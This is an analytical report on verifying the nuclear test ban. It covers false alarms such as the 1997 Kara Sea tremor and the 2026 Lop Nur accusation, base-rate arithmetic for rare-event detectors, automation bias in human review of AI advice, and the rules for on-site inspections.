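An image can be complete and authentic and still mislead the viewer. On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council satellite pictures of bunkers at Taji in Iraq. He said the bunkers held chemical munitions and that a truck beside one of them was a decontamination vehicle, there in case of a leak. The vehicles were gone in a later picture, which he took as a sign that Iraq had cleaned up before inspectors came.

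On 5 February 2003, Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council genuine satellite images as evidence that Iraq was moving chemical munitions to hide them from inspectors. Nine days later Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Council that the reported movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. After the invasion, American investigators searched Iraq and found no stockpile of chemical weapons. Searching on the ground corrected an error that closer study of the same images could not have corrected.

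A US presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure found in 2005 that analysts had seen more activity at suspected sites partly because American satellites had begun to photograph them more often. The analysts took some of the additional activity as evidence that Iraq was doing more. Using software to search far more images than people could will likewise increase the number of suspicious changes found, even if the monitored party does nothing new, so a fair comparison has to count changes per picture.

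Seismic data have misled people too. In August 1997 the CIA suspected a Russian nuclear test after a small tremor near the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, where satellites had seen people at work. Seismologists used recordings from several stations to place the tremor under the sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the site, and the CIA later accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion. PISM notes that independent experts recalled this mistake in 2026 when they questioned the American accusation about Lop Nur. More seismic data were enough to correct the 1997 error because they could show where the tremor had happened, whereas more overhead images of Iraq might not have shown what the trucks were for.

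Better object detection would not have helped much at Taji, because the mistake lay in what people inferred from the truck. A program that labelled the vehicle "truck" would have been right. A program trained on the analysts' labels might have called it a decontamination vehicle, and then mislabelled many more trucks at other sites.

### Where government image analysis stands

Shelby Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images for the US government. In *Sensing the Threat*, a paper published in August 2026 with information up to January, Pierson argues that computer vision is mature for finding changes across a wide area and for following vehicles, ships and similar objects over time. But American analysts still scan images, pick out objects and judge changes mostly by hand.

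Pierson blames institutions more than technology. Images are stored in separate compartments with different levels of secrecy, so developers often cannot get the pictures they need to retrain a program when an adversary adapts. Approval procedures keep a program at the version that officials tested. Analysts are personally responsible for their judgements, and the agencies have little guidance on what to do with a program's confidence score.

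Some of the checks Pierson wants to speed up protect against incomplete or fake data. Images used for official analysis must meet standards for consistency and provenance (a reliable record of where they came from). When the result may be used for targeting, the agencies must also check it across different sensors, conditions and times. These requirements slow the adoption of new software, but a treaty organisation would need the same checks before it accused anyone.

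Pierson recommends that software examine images first by default and that manual scanning become the exception. She supports this mainly with military experience, such as Project Maven, an American programme that used machine learning to find objects in drone video. The paper gives no detection rates for cases where opponents hide or forge things, so "mature" should be read as a judgement about routine work. Pierson warns that programs trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment and use deception. She adds that analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank or a truck, but targeting may require the exact model. Treaty monitoring often requires similar detail, for example to distinguish nuclear from non-nuclear versions of the B-52.

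### Records that would settle it

Part of the disagreement over missing data is about facts the CTBTO already has, because it knows when each station's data arrived. An annual average reveals little, since a station that delivers 98% of its data can still send nothing for a week when the data matter most. A public daily log for each station, with the operator's explanation for every gap, would be much more informative.

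Outsiders could then test whether gaps coincide with suspicious events. If a station is offline on 2% of days, about one of 50 such events should fall on a day without data. If ten did, that would be very hard to attribute to chance. The list of events would have to come from other evidence and be final before anyone looked at the log, or an accuser could choose events that matched the gaps.

Image companies could publish similar records of what they withheld, for how long and at whose request. They could also publish a short code for each image as soon as the satellite took it, computed the same way as the codes at IMS stations. The code would reveal nothing about the picture, but when the company released the image months later, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had altered the image since the code was published. If Planet had done this in March, users could have checked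 every picture in the July archive.

There is no measured error rate for detecting forgeries. To measure one, an independent team could give a mix of forged and genuine images to the people and software that a treaty would rely on. These checkers would first judge the images without any information about their origin, then with signatures and pictures from other providers. The team would have to use new image generators each time and report how many genuine images the checkers rejected as well as how many fakes they accepted. Wrongly rejected images matter because a government that can dismiss a real photograph of its missiles as a forgery gains almost as much as one that can pass off a fake.

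## Whether false alarms could start a crisis

About half the events on NET-VISA's list never reach the reviewed bulletin. These do little harm, because analysts screen them out before anyone makes an accusation. Mistaking a real earthquake or mining blast for a nuclear test is more dangerous. How often a warning of a nuclear test is right depends mostly on how rare tests are.

### The arithmetic of rare events

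Let b be the base rate, d the share of tests that a detector flags, and f the share of other events that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are real is

d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

A hypothetical system screens 40,000 seismic events a year, and one secret test takes place each decade. The system catches 95% of tests and wrongly flags 0.1% of other events. Over ten years, it would screen 400,000 events and raise about 400 false flags, or 40 a year. It would probably also flag the one real test. The expected share of real flags is therefore about 0.24% (0.95 out of 400.95).

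This detector correctly classifies 99.9% of the events it screens, but the chance that any given flag is correct is only about one in 420. An official who hears the 99.9% figure could easily mistake it for the chance that a flag is correct.

Working with odds gives the same answer. A flag is 950 times as likely after a test as after any other event (95% divided by 0.1%), so it multiplies the odds of a test by 950. That is strong evidence, but it only raises the odds from 1 in 400,000 to about 1 in 420.

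Every flag could go to a second check with the same error rates, perhaps an analyst using other stations. If the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first, its confirmation multiplies the odds that a flag is real by 950 again, and 69% of the confirmed flags are real. But the two checks together catch 90% of tests instead of 95%.

The improvement shrinks quickly if the two checks share errors. In the table, the second check repeats the first one's mistake on some false flags and errs independently on the rest.

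| False flags on which both checks make the same mistake | False flags left per decade | Share of remaining flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 69% |
| 1% | 4.4 | 17% |
| 10% | 40 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 200 | 0.4% |
| No second check | 400 | 0.24% |

Even a 1% overlap between checks makes a probable violation improbable. Checks that rely on the same station or were trained on the same bulletin may well overlap by more.

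How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If responding to a false alarm does harm F and ignoring a real test does harm M, responding is worthwhile when the probability of a test is above F/(F+M). Suppose M is 100, and F is 1 for a private question, 50 for a public accusation and 10,000 for a military response. The thresholds are then about 1%, 33% and 99%. With these invented numbers, a single flag does not justify even a private question. A flag that has passed an independent check justifies a public accusation but not a military response.

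A government can reasonably start out more suspicious of a tremor beneath a test site than of one beneath a quarry, especially if satellite images show people working at the test site. But that kind of evidence can also cause false alarms, as American officials found in 1997.

### The Kara Sea, 1997

Early on 16 August 1997 a small tremor shook the floor of the Kara Sea, east of the Russian islands of Novaya Zemlya. The Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons on the islands until 1990, and Russia had signed the test-ban treaty less than a year earlier.

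A prototype of today's IDC, then in Virginia, automatically located the tremor about an hour after it happened. Its experts studied the event a few days later and put it in nearly the same place. Richards and Kim (1997), two Columbia University seismologists writing in Nature, noted that the location estimates differed slightly but were all at sea, in water about 400 metres deep.

The nearest IMS station, in northern Norway, had recorded Soviet tests that seismologists could have compared with the new signal, but a power surge had put it out of action. They instead used a station in Finland, outside the network, that had also recorded Soviet tests. Its recording of the new event had weak P waves relative to its S waves, as is usual for earthquakes. The delay between the two waves was also about eight seconds longer than for a Soviet test, so the event was farther from the station than the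 test site was.

*Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997) gives the fullest account of what happened in Washington. On 21 August Frode Ringdal, the director of NORSAR, sent the Pentagon's nuclear treaty office a fax that included the Finnish recordings and placed the event at sea, at least 100 kilometres from the test site.

A week later The Washington Times reported that US officials suspected a nuclear test. Its Pentagon sources said early data had given "high confidence" in an explosion equivalent to 100 to 1,000 tons of TNT. Cerniello's *U.S. Investigating Seismic Event Near Russian Nuclear Test Site* reports that a Pentagon spokesman the same day described "a seismic event with explosive characteristics" but said the department had reached no conclusion. On 29 August Senator Jon Kyl treated the violation as fact and asked when the administration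 would "get serious" about it.

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*, the United States, Norway and Finland asked Russia to explain a tremor. Russia said it was an earthquake and suggested that the accusation was connected to the coming US Senate debate on the treaty. RFE/RL reported that CIA analysts had at first told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion, and that Russia demanded an apology.

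The officials were also suspicious because satellite images showed trucks, helicopters and cables at the test site, much like the preparations for earlier tests. Russia said it was working on subcritical experiments, which the treaty allows. These use chemical explosives on nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. The tremor and the activity seemed to confirm each other, although they were unrelated. If a site is busy for half of every summer even without a test, seeing activity there can at most double the odds of a test.

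People also misread the seismic data. The Washington Times cited a depth of zero as evidence against an earthquake, but analysts had set the depth to zero without measuring it, as they commonly do for small events that no nearby station records. The data centre's magnitude of 3.9 was misleading too, because it came from two stations and was not corrected for places where the rock carries waves unusually well. Sykes corrected it to about 3.25, which would correspond to an explosion of only about 50 tons.

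A classified US Air Force study of 4 September placed the event 130 kilometres from the test site and indicated that it was probably natural. Yet officials were still calling it "unresolved" late that month, and the Pentagon stopped the data centre's director from presenting the data at a research meeting. The CIA ruled out a nuclear explosion on 4 November, 80 days after the event. According to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), the CIA's panel of outside experts would not say whether the event was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. By then seismologists in four countries largely agreed that it was an earthquake.

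Machine learning did not cause this mistake. A good automatic location was available within an hour, but officials doubted it for weeks. Sykes, who supported the treaty, suspected that opponents in the Defense Department leaked the story to discredit the treaty. Sykes could not prove that motive, but the date of Ringdal's fax shows that the newspaper's sources were using outdated information.

The 1997 dispute was not exceptional. Sykes counted five small earthquakes around Novaya Zemlya since 1986, and US defence officials had called four of them suspicious or ambiguous. One of these, in January 1996, had a magnitude of 2.4 and was more than 200 kilometres from the test site, but it still made headlines as a suspected test. These false alarms led to diplomatic protests and arguments about ratification. The accounts of the 1997 dispute mention no military moves by either side.

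### Lop Nur, 2020 and 2026

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had hidden its past tests by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In a 2019 report, the US had said that China "probably" carried out tests or experiments in 2018, but had not called them a violation.

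DiNanno gave a date but no time of day. The CTBTO replied that its network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, found no sign of a test in public seismic data, according to OPB's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

The seismologist Ivan Kitov searched more closely in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), comparing IMS recordings from 21 to 23 June with those of 76 earlier events in the region. He found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. The reviewed bulletin had listed one. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests that most were mining blasts or other industrial activity. The study shows that small events are common in the region, but it cannot show what caused the disputed signal, because no analyst had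 reviewed the 30 events and Kitov did not yet know which moment the United States meant.

On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had detected a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC, according to Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and thought it looked like neither an earthquake nor a mining blast.

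The CTBTO then checked that exact time and reported the two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below its roughly 500-tonne identification level and too faint for it to judge their cause. This report was consistent with its earlier statement, but many people had probably taken that statement to mean that nothing had happened. The CTBTO's published positions for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, though positions for such faint events can be badly wrong.

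On 19 February NORSAR reported that it had also detected a small signal from the region at 09:18. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as in an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could not confirm or refute a test. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that an explosion of that magnitude might be equivalent to tens of tons of TNT, or to hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if China had muffled it.

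A larger event nearby was easier to interpret. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site looked more like those from earlier earthquakes than those from past Chinese tests. At magnitude 2.75, ground motion is about 100 times smaller, and far fewer stations can record it clearly.

Satellite images did not help either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, written for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But China could have used another part of the site, and an underground test might not leave marks visible in two pictures.

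China called the accusation "completely groundless" but did not comment on the two seismic events. The Star Tribune reported that on 23 February in Geneva, Yeaw again called the event a "probable explosion" and complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its Nevada site. PISM noted that a large conventional blast or a subcritical experiment might also explain the signal.

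#### Two arguments for believing the accusation

In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026), Christopher Ford, who once held DiNanno's current post, finds the American claim highly credible. He reasons that the United States could not have learned of China's preparations for further tests from seismic data, so officials must also have secret intelligence. That is plausible, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

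The strength of the evidence also depends on whether analysts had the date before they searched the recordings. Suppose a small event of this kind happens near the site once a week on average, so the chance of one on any given day is about 13%. If a spy's report had already pointed to 22 June, finding a signal that day could make a test up to seven or eight times as likely as before. If analysts began by searching the recordings for something that looked like an explosion, the date adds almost no evidence of a test. The United States has not said whether the date or the search came first.

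The second argument comes from *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (August 2026), a paper by the German research institute SWP. SWP accepts that the evidence is inconclusive but thinks Germany should seriously consider that China broke the norm against testing. It interprets the first event as a muffled explosion and the second as the collapse of the cavity. It multiplies the American estimate of 10 tons by 20 to 40 to allow for the muffling, which gives 200 to 400 tons. SWP argues that such a large yield points to a nuclear explosion.

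This reasoning is circular because the yield is large only if someone muffled the explosion, which is part of what the United States has to prove. The collapse theory goes beyond the CTBTO's findings, since the organisation called the two signals events, not explosions. A collapse should also happen where the explosion did. The published locations of the signals don't support that, although they may be too uncertain to rule it out.

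#### What the accusation led to

In October 2025, President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States had not yet publicly accused China of the 2020 test, so the signal did not start that policy, but officials now use it as support. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Yeaw was saying suspected Chinese tests justified preparations to resume explosive testing.

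Other governments had little evidence to judge by. In *Nuclear Testing*, a briefing for the spring 2026 review conference of the main nonproliferation treaty, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) expected the United States to seek a statement of concern about China. They were certain that the large group of non-aligned states would not criticise China on the basis of American claims. An ambiguous signal can evidently harden existing positions without changing any government's mind.

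No published evidence suggests that a machine-learning error caused this dispute either. Lori Dengler, writing for the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), guesses that AI is one reason the 2020 event attracted attention again. If so, software may have found a real violation or drawn attention to an old event that was not a violation, and the public evidence fits both.

### Would automation make a crisis more likely?

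In treaty monitoring, speed is the weakest reason to expect automation to cause a crisis. Governments already get an automatic list an hour after an event, and even the analysts' bulletin takes only two days. A state that suspects a test has time to wait for more data. In 1997 the fast result was good, but officials caused trouble by holding to an early opinion after better evidence had arrived. However, Richards and Kim warned that politicians may want a quick decision on a suspicious event days or weeks before the best data arrive. Software that sent warnings straight to a minister would make that problem worse.

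False alarms are much more dangerous in missile warning than in treaty monitoring because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether the warning was real, and he correctly judged it false. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. Seismologists studying the 1997 Kara Sea event had time to look for another station and study an aftershock that came four hours later. Because the time for checking differs so much, the way false alarms ended in one field is poor evidence of how dangerous they are in the other.

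The number of flags is a more serious concern. More sensitive software finds smaller events, which are far more common. If the system in the earlier example screened 400,000 events a year instead of 40,000, with the same error rates and the same number of tests, it would raise 400 false flags a year and only 0.02% of its flags would be real. Kitov's search found 30 events where only one had been listed. Most such events would interest nobody, but a government that already suspects its rival would have many more signals to choose from. However, the smaller events may include tests that less sensitive software would miss.

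Unexplained scores can mislead officials as well. The depth of zero in 1997 looked like a measurement but was a default setting. Officials could similarly misread a program's report of a 95% probability of an explosion if they don't know what base rate it assumed. Giving them the base rate and the reasons for the score would help.

Software can also prevent human errors. The Pentagon official whom The Washington Times quoted in 1997 relied partly on how "very sharp" the waves looked. A program that consistently compared the strength of P and S waves would have avoided that mistake and could have given an answer as soon as the Finnish data arrived. Officials had treated four out of five earthquakes around Novaya Zemlya as suspicious or ambiguous, so even imperfect software could have done better. But it might do worse in a region it had not been trained on, as Kong and colleagues' neural networks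 did.

#### Alarms that somebody causes on purpose

A hostile state might try to trigger false alarms to waste analysts' time, or to provoke an accusation it can disprove so that people would doubt the next one. If decoys doubled the false flags in the earlier example from 40 to 80 a year, the share of flags that are real would halve to 0.12%. This would be risky for the state, because its rival might believe the alarm and respond to it.

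Causing a false alarm in the seismic network takes a real explosion, which is expensive and makes others ask what happened. Placing misleading objects where a satellite will photograph them is much easier, so decoys are probably a bigger problem for image analysis.

Lawful activity can have the same effect even when no one intends to deceive, as Russia's preparations did in 1997. Sykes warned that even a chemical explosion of 20 to 50 tons at Novaya Zemlya would arouse American suspicions unless American witnesses were there. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, as The Straits Times (2026) reported. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegation against China. The United States announced the experiment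 the same day, but a state that ran one in secret would give its rivals good reason to suspect a nuclear test.

Sykes also feared that the United States would make too many false accusations and not be believed when it found a real violation. That fear has partly come true, since independent experts cited the 1997 mistake when they questioned the Lop Nur accusation 29 years later. False alarms can therefore help a country that cheats, even if they never start a crisis.

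#### Experiments on how people respond

In a 2024 survey experiment, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust its advice too much, while those who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust it. This supports the worry that officials who have had a short briefing on a detector would trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public doing a quick task, and a wrong answer had no diplomatic consequences.

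RAND ran a wargame, published in 2020, about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single game about military forces. Neither study tested how people respond to a suspicious tremor when they can question a treaty partner and have two weeks to decide, so the two studies provide little evidence about the danger from treaty detectors.

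The two seismic disputes suggest that automation would produce more ambiguous signals but do less to change how governments respond to them. In both cases, officials chose to make their accusations public while the evidence was still in doubt. Russia and China each dismissed the accusation as political, which made a calm exchange of data less likely.

### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could give serving officials and military officers the same ambiguous event and randomly vary whether the warning came from software or an analyst, whether it included the base rate, and whether participants had ten minutes or ten days to respond. They would record who asked for more data, who made a public accusation and who recommended a military response. If 20% accused the other side after an analyst's warning and 40% did after a software warning, the experiment would need about 80 people in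 each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Some of the events should be real violations, because otherwise people who never accuse anybody would appear to have the best judgment.

Governments could also log every flag that led to a diplomatic question or an accusation, record what raised the flag and how the case ended, and publish the log after ten years. Researchers could then compare how many false accusations came from software and from people, and how many real violations each found. The log would have to include the flags that officials dropped, since the public mostly learns about the ones that reach a newspaper.

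The Lop Nur dispute needs different evidence. The United States could disclose whether it had picked out 22 June before searching the seismic data, possibly without naming a source. China could release recordings from its own stations nearer the site and explain what it was doing there that day. In 1997 Sykes proposed setting off announced chemical explosions at the Nevada, Novaya Zemlya and Lop Nur sites, with foreign observers present, to give seismologists known signals to compare with suspicious ones. The Biden administration invited China and Russia to send observers to the Nevada site, and both declined. Even an on-site inspection might no longer settle the dispute, because any evidence in the ground at Lop Nur is already more than six years old.

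## Whether analysts, other sensors and inspections catch the errors

Nobody in the debate wants to rely on a detector alone. Supporters of remote monitoring compare several kinds of evidence, others trust human analysts to review the results and decide, and even sceptics accept that inspectors on the ground are hard to fool. Each of these checks is most useful if it doesn't fail in the same cases as the detector.

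### People who take advice from software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. People show it when they act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the software raised no alert. Most experiments measure only how people respond to wrong advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the preprint of their 2024 study, describes the aircraft test with 9,000 adults in more detail. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds each. After most answers, they could switch after seeing an identification from an AI system or a human analyst, which could be right or wrong. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those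 with the most. These differences are modest, and switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, wrong advice changed the answer in 3.9% of the cadets' trials and 9.0% of the comparison group's. About half of the advice was wrong, so when people received wrong advice, it changed the answer roughly 8% of the time for cadets and 18% for the comparison group. The cadets' training may explain the difference, though Kahn and colleagues could not prove it.

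Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates people's distrust of AI because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cases where participants had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

Experts make these mistakes too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and at least two weeks later with AI advice. The advice made them more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases it turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

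Studies disagree about how well experience protects people from an AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made the supposed AI right about the first ten mammograms so that the radiologists would trust it. Treaty analysts might likewise come to trust a program after years of good results.

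There are also reasons to expect treaty analysts to do better than most participants in these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their real work. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, doctors giving a second opinion were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI than one from a colleague. The IDC's analysts clearly don't accept whatever the software lists, since more than half of the software's events never reach the analysts' reviewed bulletin.

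### Violations that never reach the analyst

Rejecting a listed event shows only that analysts can catch false alarms. An event missing from the list gives them nothing to reject.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in which participants looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes on a cloudy background. People working alone found about 74% of the targets. Others saw a blue box around the shape that a simulated program had picked out. The boxes improved their overall accuracy, but when the program missed a target, they were less likely to find it than people working alone.

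False alarms were much easier to catch than missed targets, because participants only had to check the shape inside the box instead of searching the whole image. When the program was right 95% of the time, participants also overlooked more of its false alarms than when it was right half the time. Telling participants that images without a target mattered most helped them find somewhat more of the targets that the program had missed.

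The Sandia team repeated the test with photographs of cooling towers, a task closer to nuclear inspection. In Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues' *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, wrong advice made novices less accurate than they were without software, but it did not reduce the accuracy of a small group of nuclear experts. Across the two tasks, participants missed many of the targets that the software had left unmarked, often more than half. Gastelum and colleagues therefore recommend setting the software to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. The IDC made a similar choice when it tuned NET-VISA. Extra false alarms are a bigger problem when software looks for nuclear tests, which are so rare that false flags already far outnumber real ones.

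A medical study shows how completely reviewers can come to depend on the flags. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, doctors looked for 1,550 lesions in images from cameras that patients had swallowed. They missed 211 without AI and only 18 with it. But when using the software, they recorded only lesions that it had flagged.

A treaty organisation should therefore assume that analysts will miss whatever the software misses, unless it has evidence that they look for missed events themselves. The IDC has such evidence, because its analysts find events with a separate scanning program. But searching takes time, and people tend to skip checks that take effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work.

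#### Sampling the unflagged data

An organisation can measure how much the software misses by giving analysts a random sample of the data it did not flag. For seismic monitoring, it could choose hours at random and have analysts search all the recordings from those hours without seeing the software's list of events. If they found 200 real events and the list lacked 20 of them, the software's miss rate would be about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%. The hours have to be chosen at random because analysts who choose for themselves will probably look where they already expect events.

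In medical research, the false omission rate is the share of cases ruled out by software that turn out to be real. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* applies it to a program that would rule out some mammograms before a radiologist saw them. Of the scans the program ruled out, 223 (about 0.26%) were from patients with cancer. Radiologists had caught 141 of these cancers and missed the other 82. Such a study is possible because cancers are usually found eventually, whereas a hidden nuclear test may never be.

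Errors that analysts and tools both miss will go unnoticed unless someone rechecks a sample of the cases on which they agree. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested programs that detect bleeding in the brain. Two radiologists and all three programs agreed that 3,517 of 3,902 scans were negative, and only the other 385 were reviewed further, so a bleed that everyone had missed would not appear in the results. If experts had rechecked a random 300 of the agreed negatives and found no bleeding, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 3,517 scans contained any, which would still have allowed for about 35 missed cases.

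Random sampling is unlikely to find a violation. If one secret test is hidden among 400,000 events, a random sample of 4,000 has a 1% chance of including it. The organisation can use the sample to estimate how often the software misses ordinary events, but it has to insert recordings of known explosions to learn how often the software would miss those.

### When one sensor covers for another

A second kind of sensor may notice what the first one missed. If one detector catches a share p₁ of violations, another catches p₂, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one catches a violation is

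1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If one detector succeeds 60% of the time, another succeeds 50% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), so at least one succeeds 80% of the time.

The formula overstates the result when one cause makes both detectors more likely to miss. A small explosion, for example, produces weaker seismic waves and less radioactive gas. In the invented example below, half the explosions are large and half are small, and the two detectors still catch 60% and 50% of them overall.

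| Explosion | Seismic detection | Radionuclide detection | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Small | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The true average is 71%, although the formula gives 80%. Even 71% overstates the figure for a state that chooses the size of its explosion, which faces the 44% in the second row. A fault in a shared communications network, or an operator who stopped the data from several stations at once, could weaken both detectors in the same way.

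The formula also gives only the chance that at least one detector succeeds. A government that wants both kinds of evidence before it accuses anyone needs both detectors to succeed, which happens 30% of the time if they are independent (0.6 × 0.5). The second sensor can make the system more sensitive or its accusations more reliable, but no single rule for combining the two sensors can do both.

#### North Korea's six tests

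Seismic stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, but detection of radioactive gas was much less dependable. American aircraft collected radioactive debris in the region within days of the 2006 test. About two weeks after the test, the station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon-133, a gas that nuclear explosions produce. After the 2013 test, the gas took about 55 days to appear at Takasaki in Japan.

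The IMS found no gas that it could firmly link to the 2009 test, either of the 2016 tests or the 2017 test, although South Korea reported traces of xenon after the 2017 test. The 2009 result was a surprise because that explosion was larger than the first and more stations were sampling the air. Gas reaches a station only if it escapes from the ground and the wind carries it there. Xenon-133 also loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so little is left to measure if the gas escapes late.

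The network therefore found clear radionuclide evidence for two of six tests. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

Radionuclide stations supplied evidence that the 2006 and 2013 explosions were nuclear, though they did not add to the number of tests detected. Few people doubted that the other four were nuclear, because North Korea announced them and their seismic waves resembled those from earlier tests at the same site. A small, unannounced test at a new site would lack both kinds of evidence. If no radioactive gas escaped either, governments might have only an ambiguous tremor, as they do at Lop Nur.

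### What inspectors may do

Inspectors could settle such a case by going to the site. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, said in a statement that "the final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground" (CTBTO, 2025).

An inspection under the test-ban treaty needs 30 votes in the 51-member Executive Council. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining. The suspected state can't refuse an approved inspection, but it may restrict access to sensitive places unrelated to it. The Council can penalise a state that makes a frivolous request.

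The inspectors must arrive within six days of the request, partly because the radioactive evidence decays. Normally, no more than 40 may be in the country at once. The search area can be as large as 1,000 square kilometres, which would leave each inspector 25 square kilometres to cover. They may fly over the area, listen for aftershocks and take samples of gas and soil. Drilling requires another vote of the Council. An inspection can last 60 days, and the Council can extend it by up to 70 more.

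Nobody can order an inspection yet, because the Executive Council will not exist until the treaty enters into force. Until then, a suspected state would have to invite the inspectors.

The IAEA, by contrast, already inspects nuclear sites. Its stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, make it politically much easier to investigate a suspicious site than its older agreements do, and Baker found that such investigations happen much more often under them. Inspections can catch few of a detector's errors if governments can rarely agree to carry them out.

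### The exercise in Namibia

The CTBTO rehearsed an inspection in Namibia this autumn, the third exercise of its kind after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. According to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), the organisation scheduled it for 10 October to 20 November and shipped in about 150 tonnes of equipment. Participants set up a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that they searched about 900 square kilometres of the Erongo region for planted sites, close to the largest area the treaty allows.

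On 16 November Floyd told Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were taking part in the exercise. An international group had written the scenario and planted physical evidence, without using any nuclear material. One team played the inspectors, another the inspected state, and others the countries that had asked for the inspection. The teams tested equipment and procedures, including how to keep an unbroken record of who has handled each piece of evidence. That record matters because the inspected state will look for any reason to dispute a finding.

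The exercise is a better test than most available for detectors, because the organisers know what they hid and can count how much the inspectors found. But it began after the Council's vote, which could block a real inspection. The participants playing the inspected state also had much less to lose than a government with a real test to hide.

### Why an inspector should choose at random

Inspectors can't be everywhere, and a party that knows their schedule can cheat when they are away. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the early 1960s under the name "inspection games". The central result is that an inspector who inspects at random can deter even a party that knows the inspector's rule exactly.

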